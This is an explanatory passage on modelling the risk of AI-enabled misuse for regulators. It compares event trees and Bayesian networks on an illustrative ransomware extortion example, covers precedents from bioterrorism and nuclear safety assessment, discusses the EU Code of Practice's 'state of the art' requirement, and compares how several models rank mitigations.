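The extortion example without AI, which includes both weakly and strongly defended companies, shows how much the choice of structure matters. The table presents the attack first as an event tree, then as a Bayesian network in which the quality of a company's defences affects every step. Each step is conditional on the gang having completed the one before.

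| | Event tree | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Company's defences | Not shown | Weak 50%, strong 50% |
| Gang gets into the network | 0.50 | 0.8 if weak, 0.2 if strong |
| Gang reaches the important systems | 0.58 | 0.7 if weak, 0.1 if strong |
| Gang locks the files | 0.78 | 0.8 if weak, 0.2 if strong |
| Whole attack succeeds | 22.6% | 22.6% |

The network and the event tree give the same totals, but the network takes less work to update. If a survey finds that 70% of companies now have strong defences, an analyst changes one row of the network, and the chance of success falls to 13.7%. To get the same answer from the event tree, the analyst has to work out new figures for all three steps (0.38, 0.48 and 0.75).

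Analysts can also update the network with evidence from an attack in progress. Once a gang has got in, the probability that the company has weak defences rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that the gang will finish the attack doubles to 45%. But a company director can read the event tree without any training. The network also assumes that only the quality of a company's defences links the three steps. If the gang's skill links them too, the network's answer is wrong, and the extra detail may make the error harder to notice.

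### Where the disagreement lies

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported did not agree on which structure suits which kind of risk. If two groups model the same attack with different structures, their results are hard to compare. Modellers also have to choose between fixed and changing models. Defenders may respond during an attack that lasts for weeks, and a changing model could include their responses or simulate many attackers and defenders interacting. Either approach requires additional numbers that nobody has. A simpler model with frequent updates avoids that problem, but participants feared there would not be enough money or staff to keep it current.

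Participants doubted whether the available evidence justifies more detailed models. Extra steps can make a model look more precise while small errors accumulate. If experts put every step's success rate 5% too low, a three-step model underestimates the whole attack's chance of success by about 14%, and a ten-step model by about 40%. Splitting a step therefore makes sense only if there is separate evidence about its parts.

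Experts also disagree about whether to express risk in numbers or words, and the EU's Code of Practice allows both. Its examples, as given by Ziosi and colleagues, are a single label such as "moderate", a pair of labels for probability and impact, or ranges of percentages and euros. They warn that numbers can conceal uncertainty and suggest false precision. But words can conceal more than numbers do. If "moderate" covered everything from $20m to $200m a year, the extortion gangs would count as a moderate risk both before and after they got AI, although the harm rose from $40m to $108m. As a compromise, Wisakanto and colleagues propose stating the odds for each verbal level of likelihood. This works for rare events if the bands are narrow enough to show a change that would alter a regulator's decision.

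Some safety engineers don't use probability estimates to certify a system. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, for example, certifies that submarines can stay watertight and recover from flooding. As Touzet and colleagues explain, it accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests. Engineers do use probability estimates to study new hazards, including fires in lithium-ion batteries. An AI regulator could apply the Navy's rule to safeguards, because testers can attack them, but not to the number of people who will attempt an attack, because no test can measure it.

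Validation causes the most trouble. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that most worry regulators have never happened. Nobody can therefore show that a model of their risk is accurate, and waiting for one to happen would defeat the model's purpose. Workshop participants didn't resolve this, but they suggested two partial tests. Analysts can vary an uncertain figure, and if the result barely changes, an error in that figure matters less. They can also check whether the same factors remain the most important when different experts supply the estimates. A model can pass both tests and still be wrong, for instance if everyone consulted shares a mistaken belief.

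*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* borrows further tests from psychology, where researchers also have to measure things they can't observe directly. One test checks whether the network leaves out an important variable, such as the deception of employees. Another checks whether the network would have predicted a real attack campaign, given only the data available before it. The second test is much more demanding, because the people who built the network can't pass it merely by agreeing with one another.

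### What data could settle

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems caused by a lack of scientific consensus from those that arise because AI fits poorly with established risk management. They put the difficulty of modelling interdependent risks in the first group and the presentation of uncertain estimates in the second. More data would therefore help with some disputes much more than others.

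Experiments can settle arguments about single steps in an attack. In 2022, researchers modelling the effect of AI on cyberattacks found that AI matched human experts at phishing only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that in a 2024 experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on automated phishing, about the same rate as for human experts and far above the 12% for traditional phishing. Modellers can now use a measured click rate instead of a guess, though a click is only the start of an attack. The laboratory trial with 153 novices provided similar evidence for biology.

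Data could also show how much detail is useful, at least for common crimes. Teams with simple models and teams with complicated ones could each forecast the next year's ransomware attacks and compare their forecasts with what happened. The comparison would be imperfect, because different sources report very different losses, but it would still be better evidence than the modellers' opinions of their own methods.

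Some of the evidence may soon be impossible to collect. Jackson and colleagues expect it to become harder to find attacks in which AI played no part, and public records of software flaws seldom mention whether AI was involved. Without a baseline from real attacks, researchers may be able to measure uplift only by recruiting volunteers. Governments that want such a baseline should therefore collect it soon.

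Data on ransomware cannot show how many people would attempt a biological attack if AI made one easier, and no data can determine how much risk a society should accept.

### Attackers who choose

The closest precedent for these disputes is the US government's attempt to calculate the risk of bioterrorism. In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment that compared 28 biological agents. It used an event tree and relied on experts for many of the probabilities, including those for terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use. In 2008, a committee of the National Academies objected that terrorists act to achieve a goal and respond to defences, so fixed probabilities misrepresent those choices. The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

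Treating an attacker's choice of target as a fixed probability can overstate the benefit of a defence. Suppose experts think a terrorist has a 70% chance of attacking one building and a 30% chance of attacking another, and an attack on either succeeds half the time. New guards at the first building cut the success rate there to 10%. If the 70% and 30% stay fixed, the overall chance of a successful attack falls from 50% to 22%. But a terrorist who notices the guards will go to the second building, where the chance is still 50%, so the guards haven't reduced the risk of a successful attack.

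Real attackers don't always choose the best target, because they have limited information and may prefer a familiar plan. The true figure in the example therefore lies between 22% and 50%. An influence diagram, which adds choices and goals to a Bayesian network, can represent the terrorist's decision. But the modeller then has to estimate what the terrorist wants and knows, which may be as hard as estimating the original probabilities.

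The committee's criticism applies to AI misuse. A risk model that gives each gang a fixed probability of using a particular AI system leaves out displacement, so it overstates the benefit of restricting that system. The experts' estimates might be accurate when given but wrong once the government acts. A group that uses fixed probabilities should therefore recalculate the risk under each mitigation it is considering, allowing for attackers to change their plans.

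### A method that matured under criticism

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which combined fault trees and event trees, is a more encouraging precedent. It soon attracted strong criticism, and in 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. But the group considered the method sound and recommended using it more widely. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

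Two months later, equipment failures and human errors combined to cause the accident at Three Mile Island. Touzet and colleagues say that older pass-or-fail analysis had struggled to predict such a sequence, while the new methods were well suited to modelling it and became considerably more influential after the accident. Nuclear engineers now estimate risk at three levels: damage to the reactor core, the escape of radioactive material, and the effects on people and the environment.

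Regulators can reject a study's headline figures and still use its method to find weak points. AI regulators can't expect the same progress as nuclear regulators, though. Nuclear engineers could test components and count their failures over years of operation, but nobody can test terrorists that way. Three Mile Island also showed which kinds of accident deserved attention, but a single accident couldn't confirm the study's probabilities.

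### What the law means by "state of the art"

European regulators can't wait decades for a method to mature, because the Code of Practice already requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. A developer can defend almost any published method as state of the art, and the AI Office has no agreed standard for rejecting it. Careful developers also can't know in advance which method will satisfy the Office.

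Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, propose a continuing process instead of a fixed definition. Developers' own practice would not decide the matter alone, since academics, civil society and independent experts would also contribute. A method would have to meet three criteria drawn from earlier EU law:

- availability: it is technically feasible already
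- proportionality: its effectiveness justifies the burden
- verifiability: independent people can scrutinise it

The first step would be to monitor gaps in current risk management. Anyone with a better method could then submit evidence for it. Finally, the AI Office would formally assess the evidence and announce its conclusions, with support from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the AI Act.

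One objection is that the standard might change while a developer is still working to meet it, since expert estimates for a single risk model can take a month to collect. The AI Office could reduce this problem by dating its decisions and applying them only to work that begins afterwards.

Verifiability is also hard to apply as a criterion for misuse. Most outsiders can't scrutinise a biological threat model that only vetted people may read, and nobody can verify the probability of an attack that has never happened. If the AI Office interpreted the criterion as strictly as the US Navy does, it would have to exclude every numerical estimate of bioterrorism. A more practical requirement would be that an auditor can verify how the developer reached an estimate, including which experts took part, what they answered and whether the calculation is correct.

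Another problem is who would judge the methods. The memo by Eder and colleagues has 17 authors, including Papadatos, who worked on SaferAI's scenario models; Newman and Madkour, who worked on the Bayesian network proposal; and Wisakanto, who led the adaptation of nuclear and aerospace methods to AI. These four are well qualified to advise, but each helped create a method that the process might endorse. The AI Office should ask such people for evidence and leave the decision to others.

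The process may also not produce a single best method. Even then, the AI Office could rule out clearly inadequate work, such as a model that multiplies the success rates of linked steps as though the steps were independent.

### Acting on several models

The workshop came closest to agreement on using more than one model. Jackson and colleagues argue that different questions call for different models. To decide whether an AI system has crossed a limit, a regulator needs a model that is clear about risks close to that limit, but to choose mitigations, it needs one that shows how each would work. When several models address the same question, the regulator can be more confident where they agree and can use any disagreement to identify which assumptions matter most.

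Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophe have no track record of predictions, so any weights would be fairly arbitrary. A regulator can learn more by comparing their results side by side than by combining them.

Suppose three groups model the extortion gangs that use AI. The first uses average success rates and gets the earlier figure of $108m a year. The second keeps the same averages but separates weak companies, where the three steps succeed at rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, from strong ones, where they succeed at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. The third uses average rates but counts only 250 attempts a year, 100 of them due to AI, and assumes that gangs adapt to new defences.

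Each group tests three measures. Dividing companies' networks halves the success rate of the second step, a safeguard in the AI system removes the attempts that AI added, and staff training cuts the success rate of the first step by a tenth. In the third model, adaptation cancels a third of the benefit of divided networks and half the benefit of each of the other two.

| | Average company | Weak and strong companies | Gangs that adapt |
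|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm with no new measure | $108m | $216m | $72m |
| Saved by dividing networks | $54m | $108m | $24m |
| Saved by the AI safeguard | $50.4m | $100.8m | $14.4m |
| Saved by staff training | $10.8m | $21.6m | $3.6m |

The largest total is three times the smallest, but all three models rank the measures in the same order. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first two models had to produce the same ranking: each measure removes the same share of the harm in both. Only the third model, which makes different assumptions about attackers, could have produced a different one.

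A sensitivity test shows that the order of the top two measures is uncertain. The average-company model assumes that dividing networks cuts the second step's success rate by 50%, but if the cut is less than about 47%, the AI safeguard moves into first place. Staff training stays third in every model unless it is at least four times as effective as assumed, so the regulator can safely leave it until last.

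A shared ranking shows what to try first, but not whether it is worth the cost. If dividing networks cost companies $40m a year, it would be worthwhile under the first two models but not the third. The regulator would then know to investigate how many attacks there really are and how often gangs get around divided networks. A trial at a few dozen companies might answer the second question for much less than $40m.

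A regulator deciding whether to allow an AI system needs to be more cautious, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that this may require conservative assumptions and upper estimates. Suppose the limit is $150m of harm a year. The three totals average $132m, so a regulator using the average would allow the system. But companies' defences clearly vary, so the regulator has good reason to take the $216m total seriously and refuse.

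The regulator could instead allow the system on condition that the developer adds the safeguard. This would reduce the estimated harm to $115.2m in the model with weak and strong companies and to $57.6m in the other two, so all three estimates would be below the limit. A margin below the limit is necessary because all three models may omit the same pathway. The EU's Code requires a safety margin for several kinds of uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit it.
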